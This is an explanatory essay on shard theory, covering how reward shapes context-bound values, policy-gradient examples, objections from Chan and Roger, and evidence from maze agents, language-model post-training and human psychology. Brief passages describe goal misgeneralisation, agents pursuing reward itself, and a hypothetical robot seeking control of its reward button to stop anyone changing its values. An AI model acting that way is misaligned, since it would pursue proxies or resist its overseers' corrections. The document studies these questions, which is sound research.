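# What shard theory predicts about the values a learner acquires from human data

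## What shard theory says and the terms it uses

Shard theory is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. It concerns where a learner's values come from. Suppose a company trains a system on an enormous amount of human writing, then on demonstrations of good answers, then on people's ratings of the system's own answers, without ever giving it a list of values. Shard theory tries to predict what the system will end up valuing.

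One view is that capable systems end up with a single goal, which they pursue everywhere. People who expect this disagree about whether the goal would be a high score from the raters or something that happened to accompany high scores during training, such as sounding helpful. David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory: An Overview*, names these as the two rival accounts and thinks the evidence for either is thin. On both accounts, you could in principle predict the system's behaviour in a new situation by asking which action best serves the goal.

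Shard theorists expect training to produce many separate influences on behaviour, each active in some situations and inactive in others. A chatbot might have one tendency that operates when a user sounds distressed and another that operates when code fails its tests, with no single goal behind both. In 2023, Quintin Pope, one of the theory's originators, said on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, that human values look more like negotiated coalitions than like a single final objective. To predict what such a learner will do in a new situation, you would ask which situations from its past the new one resembles.

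### Terms from machine learning and decision theory

A policy is the trained system's mapping from situations to probabilities of actions. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next word, so its policy might give "Paris" a probability of 98% after "The capital of France is". Reward is the number a training process uses to decide how to change the policy. A rater's thumbs-up might count as +1.

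Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, where they learn to predict large amounts of mostly human-written text. A model trained on thousands of recipes will predict "oven" after "preheat the". Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If raters prefer short answers, the model learns to give them. During training, a learner may also form a world model, an internal representation of how things are and what its actions would lead to. A chess program's world model might represent that moving a particular bishop would expose the queen.

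The remaining terms come from decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome according to how good it is; an agent that cared only about diamonds might assign each outcome the number of diamonds in it. Since actions rarely have certain results, the theory ranks them by expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

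Here a is an action, and the sum runs over the outcomes o that might follow it. Suppose one plan yields ten diamonds for certain, and another yields thirty with probability one half and otherwise none. The second has the higher expected utility (15 against 10), so the diamond-lover chooses it. A utility maximiser is an agent whose choices all maximise the expected value of one fixed utility function.

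In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner (2022) distinguishes reward from utility, which are easy to confuse because both are numbers and more of either looks better. Utility expresses how good an outcome is by an agent's own standards, whereas reward is an event in training that changes the network, which Turner compares to a chisel. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever routines it has for recognising trash, seeking it out and putting it away. Turner argues that, by default, the robot does not also come to rank outcomes by how much reward they contain.

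### Shards, values and contexts

Pope and Turner define a "value" as any contextual influence on decision-making. This is much broader than the ordinary meaning and includes both caring for a friend and being drawn to a donut. They know this sounds odd, and Leon Lang's *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023) quotes their suggestion to say "donut shard" instead of "donut value". A shard is a set of learned computations that similar past reinforcement built and that produce such an influence in certain contexts.

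*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, gives a version of the standard example, friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to visit or telling a joke. After enough episodes the person has a friendship shard, which favours such thoughts in similar circumstances. Beren Millidge's *An ML Interpretation of Shard Theory* (2022) describes shards in engineering terms as cached behaviours, meaning that the learner reuses behaviour that was rewarded before instead of working out what would be rewarded now.

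Shards vary widely in size. Udell imagines a baby who gets a lollipop onto its tongue more or less by accident, which reinforces a small circuit, or subshard, for reaching towards bright red disks. If crying tends to bring lollipops within reach, reinforcement strengthens the crying too, and the two pieces of behaviour link up. A typical adult shard is a long chain or cluster of such pieces.

"Context" is the most flexible of the terms. It covers every input to a learned computation, including the learner's own thoughts as well as its surroundings. In an AXRP interview, Pope gave the example of a shard that activates when someone notices their thinking turning rude and steers their next thought somewhere kinder, without any change an onlooker could see. This is plausible as psychology, but it makes the theory harder to test. Two occasions that look identical from outside may differ in context,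 and a shard theorist can always appeal to that difference when behaviour fails to match a prediction. The problem is smaller in tests on artificial networks, because researchers can record what goes on inside them.

This influence can affect which plans people think of as well as how they choose among them, a distinction Pope drew in the same interview. Someone asked how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters carrying her out. They don't first think of an explosion that throws her body clear and then reject it, because their values have already shaped the options before they start comparing them.

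An example from Filan best shows how a shard-based agent differs from a utility maximiser. Some people keep Oreos out of sight because they know they would eat them. An agent with fixed utilities for eating an Oreo and for being fit would weigh one against the other, and would gain nothing by hiding the packet from itself. Hiding it makes sense if seeing the biscuit activates one influence and planning the week activates others, because the others can then act while the first is idle.

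A shard differs from a reflex, such as the knee-jerk, because it is learned rather than innate. The smallest shards are still close to reflexes, and Udell describes them as fixed sequences of behaviour that an observation sets off. Larger shards can draw on a world model. For example, a child with a large enough juice shard may walk to the kitchen because they remember a carton in the fridge.

A subagent usually means a smaller rational agent inside the larger one, with its own utility function. A shard need not rank outcomes outside the contexts that activate it, or do any planning itself; it might only influence the whole learner's planning. The distinction is less clear for the largest shards, which Udell models as parties to a negotiation, making them nearly subagents. Some subagent models also allow for parts that run on habit and are inactive most of the time.

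A personality trait such as conscientiousness summarises how a person tends to behave across many situations. One person may meet every deadline at work and let the dishes pile up, while another does the reverse, and both may get the same score on a questionnaire. Shard theory is about the detail that the score leaves out, namely which situations trigger which behaviour and what past reinforcement produced that pattern.

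### Where the theory came from

The main statement of the theory is *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum by Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith. The series began in July, when Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI and Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University. The first posts argued that humans are an underused source of evidence about alignment and that the genome cannot directly specify most human values. Turner's post on reward came next, followed in September by the central essay on human values.

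That essay assumes that the cortex starts life with little useful structure, that it learns by predicting its own inputs, and that simple inborn circuits reinforce some of what it does. Pope sees the same pattern in language models, which learn mostly by prediction and then receive a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning. The argument for extending the theory from people to machines depends on this resemblance, so anyone who doubts the resemblance has less reason to accept the extension.

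The label "shard theory" covers both a theory of how people acquire values and a way of thinking about AI training, which caused some confusion from the start. *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight* (Anthis, 2022) divides the programme into the four parts named in its title. Jacy Reese Anthis thought the work so far had been to build a language in which someone might later state a theory, and that replacing "shard" with "value" in the central essay would lose very little. Turner conceded in a reply that calling it a theory may have been a mistake. It did not yet make precise predictions, though Turner thought it already made informal ones.

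### Nine theses and a missing definition

In December 2022 the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan condensed the programme into nine theses. They have become the usual checklist. *What Should We Think About Shard Theory in Light of Chain-of-Thought Agents?* (2026), a forum discussion about models that write out their reasoning before they answer, still starts from them. In paraphrase, with an asterisk on those that concern which values a trained system acquires:

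1. Agents are well described as being made of shards.*
2. Shards mostly concern things in the learner's world model, such as juice or friends, and not raw sensations or reward.*
3. Active shards influence planning in ways that reinforcement has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor guide to what the trained agent aims at.*
5. Agentic shards, meaning those that pursue a goal strategically across contexts, will gain control over the rest.*
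6. The values that form depend heavily on the course of training, and relatively little on the architecture of the network.*
7. Engineers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing the schedule of rewards.
8. Goal misgeneralisation is not a problem for alignment.
9. Shard theory is a good model of how human values form.

Goal misgeneralisation, the subject of the eighth thesis, means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal other than the one the trainers intended. The thesis is that this need not be a problem, because engineers who understood how rewards turn into values could aim directly at good values. It would then not matter whether those values matched the reward function. This argument depends entirely on the seventh thesis, which Chan thought would be hard to achieve in practice.

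Chan's more basic complaint was that nobody had precisely defined a shard. There was no procedure for listing the shards in a trained network, and no account of how much weight each one carries or how they combine to produce an action. The gap matters because observers can easily find fragments in behaviour after the fact. A chess engine whose only goal is winning plays differently in the opening and the endgame, and an observer could label these differences an "opening shard" and an "endgame shard". Different behaviour in different contexts is therefore weak evidence for shard theory. Better evidence would show that the fragments have different goals and that they conflict when their contexts overlap.

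Lang found another problem with the definition, which on Lang's reading covers only computations that were useful for obtaining reward in the past. If an agent does something pointless just before it does something that earns reward, training will probably strengthen both behaviors. The pointless habit is then part of the network but, by definition, not part of any shard. The network therefore contains other learned material besides shards, and we can't tell from the definition how much there is of each.

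Lang recommends judging shard theory's claims one at a time instead of asking whether the whole theory is true. Many of the claims don't involve shards, and a person can accept those without having a view on what the pieces inside a network look like. Lang accepted outright that the whole course of training determines how an agent behaves, and tentatively accepted that people learn most of their values within their lifetimes. Lang took no position on the claims about shards themselves, such as that each is inactive most of the time or that they jointly settle on coherent plans, and asked for experiments on real networks.

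### What the theory predicts

In his reply to Anthis, Turner makes an informal prediction about an agent trained on mazes in which it starts on the left and the exit, a red square, is always somewhere on the right. He expected the agent to acquire at least two influences, one towards the right and one towards red things. It would competently head right when nothing red was in view and competently make for red squares when they were visible. On the one-goal view, the agent would instead learn to search for some fixed target and would search for it in any maze. Turner's example is a case of the first prediction, that training produces many influences. That prediction would fail if a single objective accounted for what the agent does across all such mazes.

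The second is that each influence stays tied to contexts like those in which training built it. When Filan asked on AXRP whether shard theory implies that we will not get systems that optimise for roughly the same thing regardless of context, Pope agreed, with the qualification that someone could perhaps build such a system but it would be useless. One language model had come close. After too much training towards positive sentiment, it steered every conversation to a wedding party, and when it could not, it ended the document and began a new one about a wedding party. If people taught an otherwise capable system a value in one narrow setting and that value then appeared everywhere, this would count against the prediction.

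Third, the influences should concern things in the world, such as the exit of the maze or the user's problem, and not the reward that came with them. This can be tested in cases where an agent can get the reward without doing the task. An agent that reliably took that option would be what Turner calls a reward optimiser.

Shard theorists agree least on the fourth prediction, that the influences will not merge into one simple goal. Udell wrote in 2022 that shards which negotiated perfectly would together behave much like a utility maximiser, and Chan's fifth thesis is that the strategic shards take over. On AXRP, Pope described once believing that shards would strike every beneficial bargain, but later coming to think that this would take too much computation. One contributor to the 2026 discussion considers the theory a fair description of current language models but expects smarter and more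 reflective ones to become maximisers, perhaps of reward. Whether these views contradict the prediction depends largely on the word "simple". A merged utility function with a term for every shard would be enormously complicated, and an agent that maximised it would behave very differently from one that wanted only diamonds.

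## How reward builds context-triggered influences

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts in some situation and sometimes receives a reward. The learning process then credits some of the preceding thoughts and actions for the reward, a step called credit assignment, and makes them more likely in similar situations. The learner therefore enters the next situation with a slightly different policy. Shard theorists think that values form over many thousands of rounds of this cycle.

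### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner illustrate the loop with a story, which they describe as speculative, about a baby and a pouch of apple juice. Suppose the genome builds in a circuit that detects sugar on the tongue and issues a reward if the baby is hungry. The baby happens to grab a pouch and sips from it. The reward strengthens whatever produced the grab, which at this age is little more than a reflex to move an arm towards a pouch in the middle of the visual field. A baby with only this reflex does nothing about juice behind her, because nothing in her head represents it.

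A few months later she has the beginnings of a world model, built mostly by predicting what she will see and feel next. One day she has a rough idea that there is juice behind her, and she happens to turn round. She sees the pouch, the old reflex fires, and she drinks. Credit assignment now reinforces the turn as well as the grab, so she becomes more likely to turn round when her world model places juice behind her. After enough such episodes she learns a simple kind of planning, in which her behaviour depends on her predictions. For example, she makes whichever movement she expects to bring a pouch into view.

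The computations that the reward strengthened were all about a pouch, where it was and how to reach it. A computation of the form "if this will set off my sugar circuit, do it" played no part in the baby's decisions, so the reward could not strengthen it. This is why, on Pope and Turner's account, she comes to value juice and not the activity of her sugar circuit. They also argue that an adult juice-lover who learned that an implanted electrode could stimulate the circuit directly would predict drinking less juice after the operation, so the juice shard would weigh against having it.

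In Turner's argument, what a reward strengthens depends on what the learner was thinking at the time. In his example, if someone goes out for pizza because it will be fun to see their friends, the reward from the first bite strengthens that line of thought. If they go because they are thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be, it strengthens that thought instead, and over many meals they come to care more about reward. In 2022 Turner saw no particular reason for a learner to start out with thoughts about reward. In 2025 he added a note conceding that he had not understood how pretraining would make such thoughts available to a language model early in reinforcement learning, and that training on human ratings may well strengthen them. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether it does.

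Juice is also an easy case, because a simple circuit can detect sugar. It is harder to explain why people who send an embarrassing text message while drunk feel something like a penalty the next day, since no circuit in the genome can detect such a message. Pope and Turner admit that they don't really understand how this happens. On AXRP, Pope suggested that the genome supplies crude signals, such as the patterns of brain activity that accompany strong emotions, and that the brain learns which concepts in its world model predict them. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* compares the theory with the psychology and neuroscience of learning. It finds that the emphasis on context resembles what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences on learning, which may make people's values less local than the juice story suggests.

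### The update rule

In artificial systems the loop has an exact form. A policy gradient method adjusts the policy's weights, written θ, so as to raise the reward that the policy can expect. Take a single decision in situation s, where each action a brings a reward R(a). The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π(a | s) × R(a)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, and the sum runs over the possible actions. The direction in which J rises fastest is its gradient, ∇J. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient is Σ ∇π(a | s) × R(a). The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π = π × ∇log π, and substituting this yields

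∇J(θ) = Σ π(a | s) × R(a) × ∇log π(a | s)

The right-hand side is an average over the actions that the policy itself takes. The learner therefore doesn't need to know what the other actions would have earned. It can take one action, observe the reward R, and change its weights by

θ ← θ + α × R × ∇log π(a | s)

This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method. It shifts the weights in the direction that makes the action just taken more probable in that situation, by an amount proportional to the reward. The learning rate, α, scales each step. In a longer episode, REINFORCE makes the same adjustment for every action, multiplied by the reward that came after it. This credit assignment is crude because an irrelevant action before the reward gets as much credit as a useful one, and it takes many episodes to distinguish them.

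Suppose now that the baby is a policy with two actions, grabbing and waiting, and that she responds to two cues, juice in view and being in the kitchen. Each action has one weight for each cue. An action's score is the sum of its weights for the cues that are present, and a softmax function turns the two scores, g for grabbing and w for waiting, into a probability:

P(grab) = e^g / (e^g + e^w)

All the weights start at zero, so she grabs with probability 0.5 whatever is in front of her. The learning rate is 0.5. One day both cues are present, she grabs, and she receives a reward of 1. For a softmax policy, the gradient for each grabbing weight whose cue is present is 1 − P(grab), which is 0.5. For each waiting weight it is −P(wait), or −0.5. Each grabbing weight therefore rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and each waiting weight falls by 0.25. Her behaviour afterwards depends on which cues are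 present:

| Cues present | Score for grabbing | Score for waiting | P(grab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice and kitchen | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| One of the two | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A single reward has produced a contextual influence. It is strongest in the situation where the reward came, weaker in a situation that shares one feature with it, and absent in a situation that shares none.

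The kitchen has also gained exactly as much influence as the juice, although only the juice contained any sugar. The update does not check whether a cue had anything to do with the reward, so whatever accompanies reward gains influence along with its cause. Later experience can separate the two, though less easily than one might expect. If the baby grabs at nothing in an empty kitchen and receives a reward of zero, the update is also zero and the useless habit survives. She needs a penalty. With a reward of −1, her probability of grabbing in an empty kitchen falls from 0.62 to 0.53, while the figure for juice outside the kitchen stays at 0.62. (Practical algorithms often subtract a typical reward from the actual one, so that a disappointing result acts as a penalty.)

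In this example, two situations are similar if they share cues that someone has listed in advance. A deep network learns its own features, so what counts as similar depends on what it has already learned. On AXRP, Pope described an experiment in which researchers trained a network to judge whether points lay inside a circle. By the end of training, a correction at one point on the boundary tended to change the radius of the whole circle instead of making a small exception for that point. Turner expects behaviour to generalise in a similar way, so that a learner that already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general. The contexts that trigger a shard could therefore be much broader than the occasions on which reward arrived, and hard for an outsider to predict.

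### Reward as a chisel

In the REINFORCE formula, R only multiplies the size of a change to the weights. This is what Turner means by comparing reward to a chisel. Reward shapes the policy, which need not contain any representation of reward. He suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the usual word suggests that the learner must find it pleasant or want more of it.

Suppose a trainer rewards Turner's trash-collecting robot by pressing a button, and the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button. It could press the button itself, but it would know that doing so would make it more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to tidy up. On Turner's account, the computations that now guide its choices are about tidying up, so it would have a reason not to press the button. Pope adds that the robot might still want control of the button, to prevent anyone from changing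 its values.

Textbooks commonly define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward, and there are theorems to support them. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with an estimated value V for every state of the world and repeatedly updates each entry:

V(s) ← max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × V(s′)]

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. A large reward gradually raises the values of all the states from which the agent can reach it. Under the right conditions the table converges, and an agent that always moves towards the highest value collects as much discounted reward as possible.

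Turner asks what this would imply for a person. Suppose that taking cocaine would be extremely rewarding and that the nearest supply is on the other side of the world. After enough updates, value iteration would lead the person to fly there. Most people never make the trip, because their learning doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. Value iteration's table covers every state and action, whereas people learn from the small part of the world they have visited, and an agent that tried every action would soon die. People can also deliberately limit their experience, for example by staying away from cocaine because they know it is addictive.

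Even if their conditions held, the theorems would not settle what an agent values, because they describe only how much reward a policy collects in the environment where it learns. If juice always brings the sugar reward there, an agent that wants juice and an agent that wants reward will both collect the maximum. Their behavior will differ only when juice and reward are separated. Turner's argument is mainly about policy gradient methods, and he grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches explicitly for the actions with the highest expected reward, would pursue reward.

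### Does the order of experience matter?

The sixth of Chan's theses is that an agent's final values depend heavily on the course of its training and relatively little on its architecture. The first half follows partly from the update rule. Suppose the baby is rewarded for grabbing juice outside the kitchen until she grabs it with probability 0.95, and is then rewarded once for grabbing it in the kitchen. The update is proportional to 1 − P(grab), which is now only 0.05, so the kitchen gains almost no influence, and she grabs in an empty kitchen with probability 0.51. If the grab in the kitchen had come first, that probability would have been 0.62, and later practice outside the kitchen would not have changed it. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking".

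History has a further effect on learners that gather their own experience, because their early actions determine what they can learn from later. Chan gives the extreme case of an agent that starts out pessimistic about every action and always picks the one that looks best. Once it finds a route that gives any reward, it follows that route forever.

The largest set of relevant experiments on small agents comes from Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 1,000 agents to reach a line of a particular colour in simple mazes, and then gave them a choice between two objects. In one test, 100 agents that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Many chose the line and others chose the gem. Nearly all of them still navigated well, and they differed only in the random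 seed, which set their initial weights and the mazes they trained on. Their choices differed because screens encode yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent could learn to find the line through either colour channel, and nothing in training favoured one over the other. As with the kitchen and the juice, either cue could take over, but here chance decided which one did. The reward function therefore did not determine the goal. The experiment is weaker evidence about the order of experience, because a seed changes several things at once.

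Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of training order on language models in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and trained three models on controlled mixtures of the two groups' answers. All the models began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers. Some were then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both. DPO raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. GRPO is a policy gradient method that samples several answers and reinforces those that score above the rest.

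All the methods tended to exaggerate the majority opinion, but DPO followed by GRPO did so least, and GRPO followed by DPO did so strongly. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers hardly differ, which leaves GRPO little to reinforce. The factor of 1 − P(grab) stalled the baby's learning for much the same reason.

Their most interesting result for shard theory is that a model's training history can evidently affect how easily further training changes its answers, in ways its current answers don't reveal. The researchers took models that had been through three stages of training and trained them further towards the other party's answers. This flipped 28% of the relevant answers in models that had leaned Democratic at both the first and last stages, but 83% in models that had started out leaning Republican and ended up leaning Democratic. With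 two stages of training, the gap was much smaller, at 26% against 37%.

Later training can override earlier training, however. A second round of SFT erased the original preference, however extreme, in every model Liu and colleagues tested. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that SFT sets most of a model's expressed values, often very early. When they trained a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Preference training afterwards usually changed less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same positions, so it may not show that early values resist later ones. When they built a dataset in which the preferred and rejected answers clearly disagreed, preference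 training did change the model's values.

Pope himself has played down the importance of order. In a note added to the AXRP transcript, he wrote that deep learning "just isn't that delicate / order dependent", and cited a study in which image classifiers with different architectures learned images in much the same order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, report this pattern on several image benchmarks and one text benchmark, with more powerful networks learning extra examples after the shared ones. The pattern disappeared on some synthetic datasets. In *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021), four architectures trained on the same collection of small photographs tended to get the same images right at the same stage of training.

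These results support the half of the thesis that concerns architecture, since different networks learned the same things easily. They are weaker evidence for the other half, because the classifiers all learned from fixed collections of labelled images and nobody tested whether a different image order would have produced different habits. Pope's remark is still hard to reconcile with very strong path dependence, and the maze experiments suggest how to limit the claim. Nearly all the agents learned the same thing when the training data determined what to do, as in getting through the maze, but small accidents decided what they learned when the data left a choice open.

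The evidence on architecture is mixed as well. Pope points out that people who lose one hemisphere of the brain shortly after birth behave much like everyone else. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the sequence of training methods mattered more than the choice among three models, although all three were transformers of similar size. Chan, however, cites toy networks trained to add numbers on a clock face. A one-layer transformer solves the problem with three to five frequencies, while a simpler kind of network with about as many parameters uses up to fifty. Even transformers with identical architecture and data ended up using different frequencies when the random seed changed. Chan sees this as a reason to doubt that engineers will be able to predict the values that a given course of training produces.

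### Chan's objection: broad training selects for pursuing reward

If the kitchen gains influence only because it happened to accompany the juice, enough variety in training should remove that influence. Chan bases an objection on this reasoning. As developers train a system on more kinds of task, fewer features accompany reward in all of them. A system that pursues an imperfect correlate of reward will sometimes lose reward, and training will select against it until the remaining system pursues some representation of reward itself. Chan accepts that reward works like a chisel but thinks "the agent maximises reward" is still a good first approximation, much as Newton's mechanics is a good approximation to Einstein's.

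The first step of this argument has experimental support. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward came from a coin at the end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agents ran competently to the end of the level and missed it. They also trained agents on levels where the coin's position varied. The more it varied, the more reliably these agents went for the coin, because reaching the end of the level no longer reliably coincided with reward. These agents had learned to pursue the coin, but the experiment cannot show that they cared about reward, since the coin and the reward still always came together.

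Turner argues that selection for reward equally selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as reaching the coin, so it gives no special advantage to agents that care about reward. Selection also acts only on what agents actually do. Turner compares the argument from selection to predicting that wolves will evolve sniper rifles because armed wolves would be fitter. Similarly, if a precise sequence of 300 moves in a video game would trigger a glitch worth a million points, an agent that exploited the glitch would outscore all others, but no agent is likely to stumble on the sequence for training to reinforce.

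These replies work best for one task at a time. When there are many tasks, Chan can answer that reward is the only thing they all have in common. A shard theorist might say that a system doesn't need one motive for all of them. Wanting coins in platform games and good rhymes in sonnets would earn full reward in both, and the variety of tasks wouldn't cause training to remove either influence. Turner concedes that breadth could favour reward in another way. If a system thinks about reward during every task, all the tasks strengthen those thoughts, while each task-specific influence is strengthened only by its own task. Chan's objection is therefore much stronger for a language model that already knows what a reward is than for an agent that has only seen mazes.

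### Roger's objection: a neural network would do the same

Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, doubted that shard theory predicts anything new. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, has one part that proposes moves, which it learned largely by predicting the moves of human experts, and another, the value function, that learned from wins and losses to estimate how good a position is. Roger thought the juice story described much the same arrangement, with a collection of shards in place of the value function. But the value function is a neural network, and neural networks routinely learn to respond differently in different contexts. If shard theory is only the claim that values are contextual, it adds nothing to describing the value function as a neural network.

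A network could in principle compute almost any function of its context, but shard theory restricts which ones to expect. For example, Pope and Turner imagine someone claiming that people become timid around tall sunflowers. A network could easily implement this, but shard theory predicts that it won't happen, because nobody's past contains a reward or penalty that would have taught it. The theory also differs from Roger's picture in what the learned pieces do. AlphaGo's second part grades positions, whereas a shard pushes for or against particular thoughts and actions.

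This answers the objection only in part. People already knew that sunflowers don't make anyone timid, and Pope accepts that most of the theory's successes so far are explanations of known facts. Much of the restriction also comes from the update rule, which anyone who trains networks by policy gradient already accepts. Roger's doubt is most serious for the idea that a network contains separable pieces rather than one tangled function that varies with context. To defend that idea, researchers have to look inside a network and find the pieces, as Turner's group tried to do with one trained to find cheese in mazes.

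The mechanism is easier to test. Researchers could train two groups of agents on the same task for the same total reward, but with a different cue present during each group's rewarded actions, and then separate the cues. The mechanism predicts that each group will follow the cue it trained with. It would be strong evidence against the mechanism if both groups behaved alike across enough random seeds to rule out luck, or if a cue that had never accompanied a rewarded action had as much influence as one that always had.

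## How far human values depend on context

Pope and Turner developed their theory to explain people, but human psychology also bears on language models in two ways. First, if brains and language models learn by similar means, the way people acquire values is a guide to how models will. Second, people wrote most of the text that models learn from, so human psychology would matter even if brains and networks learned quite differently. Someone who is generous to colleagues and ruthless towards competitors will act and write differently in the two settings, and a model that imitates them well has to reproduce the difference. If the same person has one stable set of values that only looks different from case to case, their writing carries traces of that too, and a good enough learner might recover it.

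Varied behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, just as it isn't for the chess engine that plays its openings and endgames differently. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the situation changes but the outcomes at stake stay the same.

### What the theory assumes about the brain

The first of the central essay's three assumptions is that the cortex (the outer layer of the brain, which does much of our perceiving and planning) learns from scratch. This means that genes set the large-scale wiring, such as which areas connect to which, but leave the small-scale connections more or less random for experience to adjust. An image-recognition network starts out similarly, since engineers decide how its layers connect and then set the weights to random numbers.

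The other two assumptions concern prediction and reward. Researchers call learning by prediction self-supervised because nobody has to label the answers. For example, a child who hears half of a familiar sentence predicts the rest and then finds out whether the guess was right.

On AXRP, Pope defended the comparison with artificial networks by citing studies of language. Researchers recorded people's brain activity as those people processed text, and gave the same text to a language model. A linear formula could predict the brain recordings from the model's internal activity, and its predictions were much more accurate for a trained model than for an untrained one. This supports the assumption about prediction much more than the one about reward, because two systems can represent a sentence in the same way and still have different values.

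The genome has about three billion base pairs, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, so the genome can't specify each connection individually. This is a common argument that the brain must learn from scratch. But a short computer program can draw an enormous and perfectly regular pattern, and the genome's size doesn't tell us how much order it could similarly create by following rules.

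### What the genome can reach

Turner also argues, in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), that genes cannot directly encode most values. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. They expect it to learn what a tree is, but before training they don't know which part of the network will represent trees, or in what form, so they can't yet write a program that reads off how many trees the AI thinks there are. Turner thinks the genome has the same problem with a concept like death. The neurons that represent death probably differ from person to person, so the genome can't build a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone is thinking about death. By the same reasoning, it can't detect that someone is thinking about cheating on their partner, or that they consider another person high-status.

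Nerve cells from the retina arrive in predictable places, so Turner accepts that genes could build a circuit there that detects cute faces and issues a reward.

Turner points out that people who are blind from birth care about other people, even though their brains develop such different functional areas that a circuit that relied on the concept of a person being in the usual place would miss it. This is his reply to the suggestion that concepts also form in predictable places, with the concept of a person always in roughly the same position relative to the areas that detect shapes.

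But the genome might find a concept by what activates it. It could store the equivalent of a few compressed pictures of trees and, once the brain has developed, connect to whichever neurons respond to them most strongly. A review published under Turner's essay proposes another route. Circuits that regulate the body evolved long before the cortex, which learns partly by predicting their signals. When someone thinks about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, the thought triggers the old fear response, so the genome doesn't need to locate that thought. Turner replied that some of this probably happens, but asked for evidence that it gives the genome meaningful access to abstract concepts. In notes added to the essay, Turner had put the chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events at 8%, and later at 3%.

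Pope's version of the claim allows for more genetic influence. He and Filan discussed experiments in which rats that were short of salt for the first time approached something they remembered as salty, even if they used to avoid it. Pope explains this the same way he explained embarrassing text messages. The brain learns to link a crude inborn signal, in this case a salty taste, to things in its world model. He thinks genes could influence religiosity in a similar way. An inborn circuit might respond to the pattern of brain activity that accompanies awe, and some people's circuits might reward awe more than others'.

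The salt experiments are a problem for the simplest form of shard theory. The rats had never been rewarded for approaching the salt, so past reinforcement of that behaviour can't explain why they wanted it. And if the genome can link its signals to learned concepts this well, there is less practical difference between a value that genes encode and one they only make easy to learn.

### Known behaviour that the theory explains

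*Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* observes that people feel more obliged to rescue a child drowning in front of them than a child far away. Shard theory attributes this difference to how people learned to care about others. When helping earned them approval as children, or let them see a friend cheer up, the person they helped was mostly someone in view. A child drowning nearby resembles those occasions much more closely than a paragraph in a charity's letter does.

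The same explanation extends to people's insensitivity to numbers. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group heard that the measure would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If the thought of an oil-soaked bird activates the concern, a larger number of birds adds little to it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave much the same explanation without referring to shard theory.

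Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience show how far a change in circumstances can alter what ordinary people do. An experimenter told volunteers to give another man increasingly severe electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram reports how many of the 40 volunteers in each version continued to the maximum of 450 volts:

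| Situation | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The victim is in another room and pounds on the wall | 65% |
| The victim is in the same room | 40% |
| The volunteer has to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 10% |
| Someone else gives the shocks while the volunteer assists | 92.5% |

A shard theorist would say that the victim's cries and the experimenter's orders activate different influences, and that each version changes their relative strength. The figures also fit fixed values. A man who never changed how much weight he gave to sparing others pain or to obeying orders might still obey in one version and refuse in another, because hurting someone by hand is a different act from helping a colleague do it. Each version also used different volunteers, so the table can't show how much any one man would have varied. Even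 in the first version, 35% refused at some point.

Food choices are better evidence. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. Among workers who would get the snack late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry, 78% of those who were hungry when asked chose something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who had recently eaten. Among workers who would get it just after lunch, the figures were 42% and 26%. Hunger at the time of choosing made a large difference, although it had no bearing on how the snack would taste a week later.

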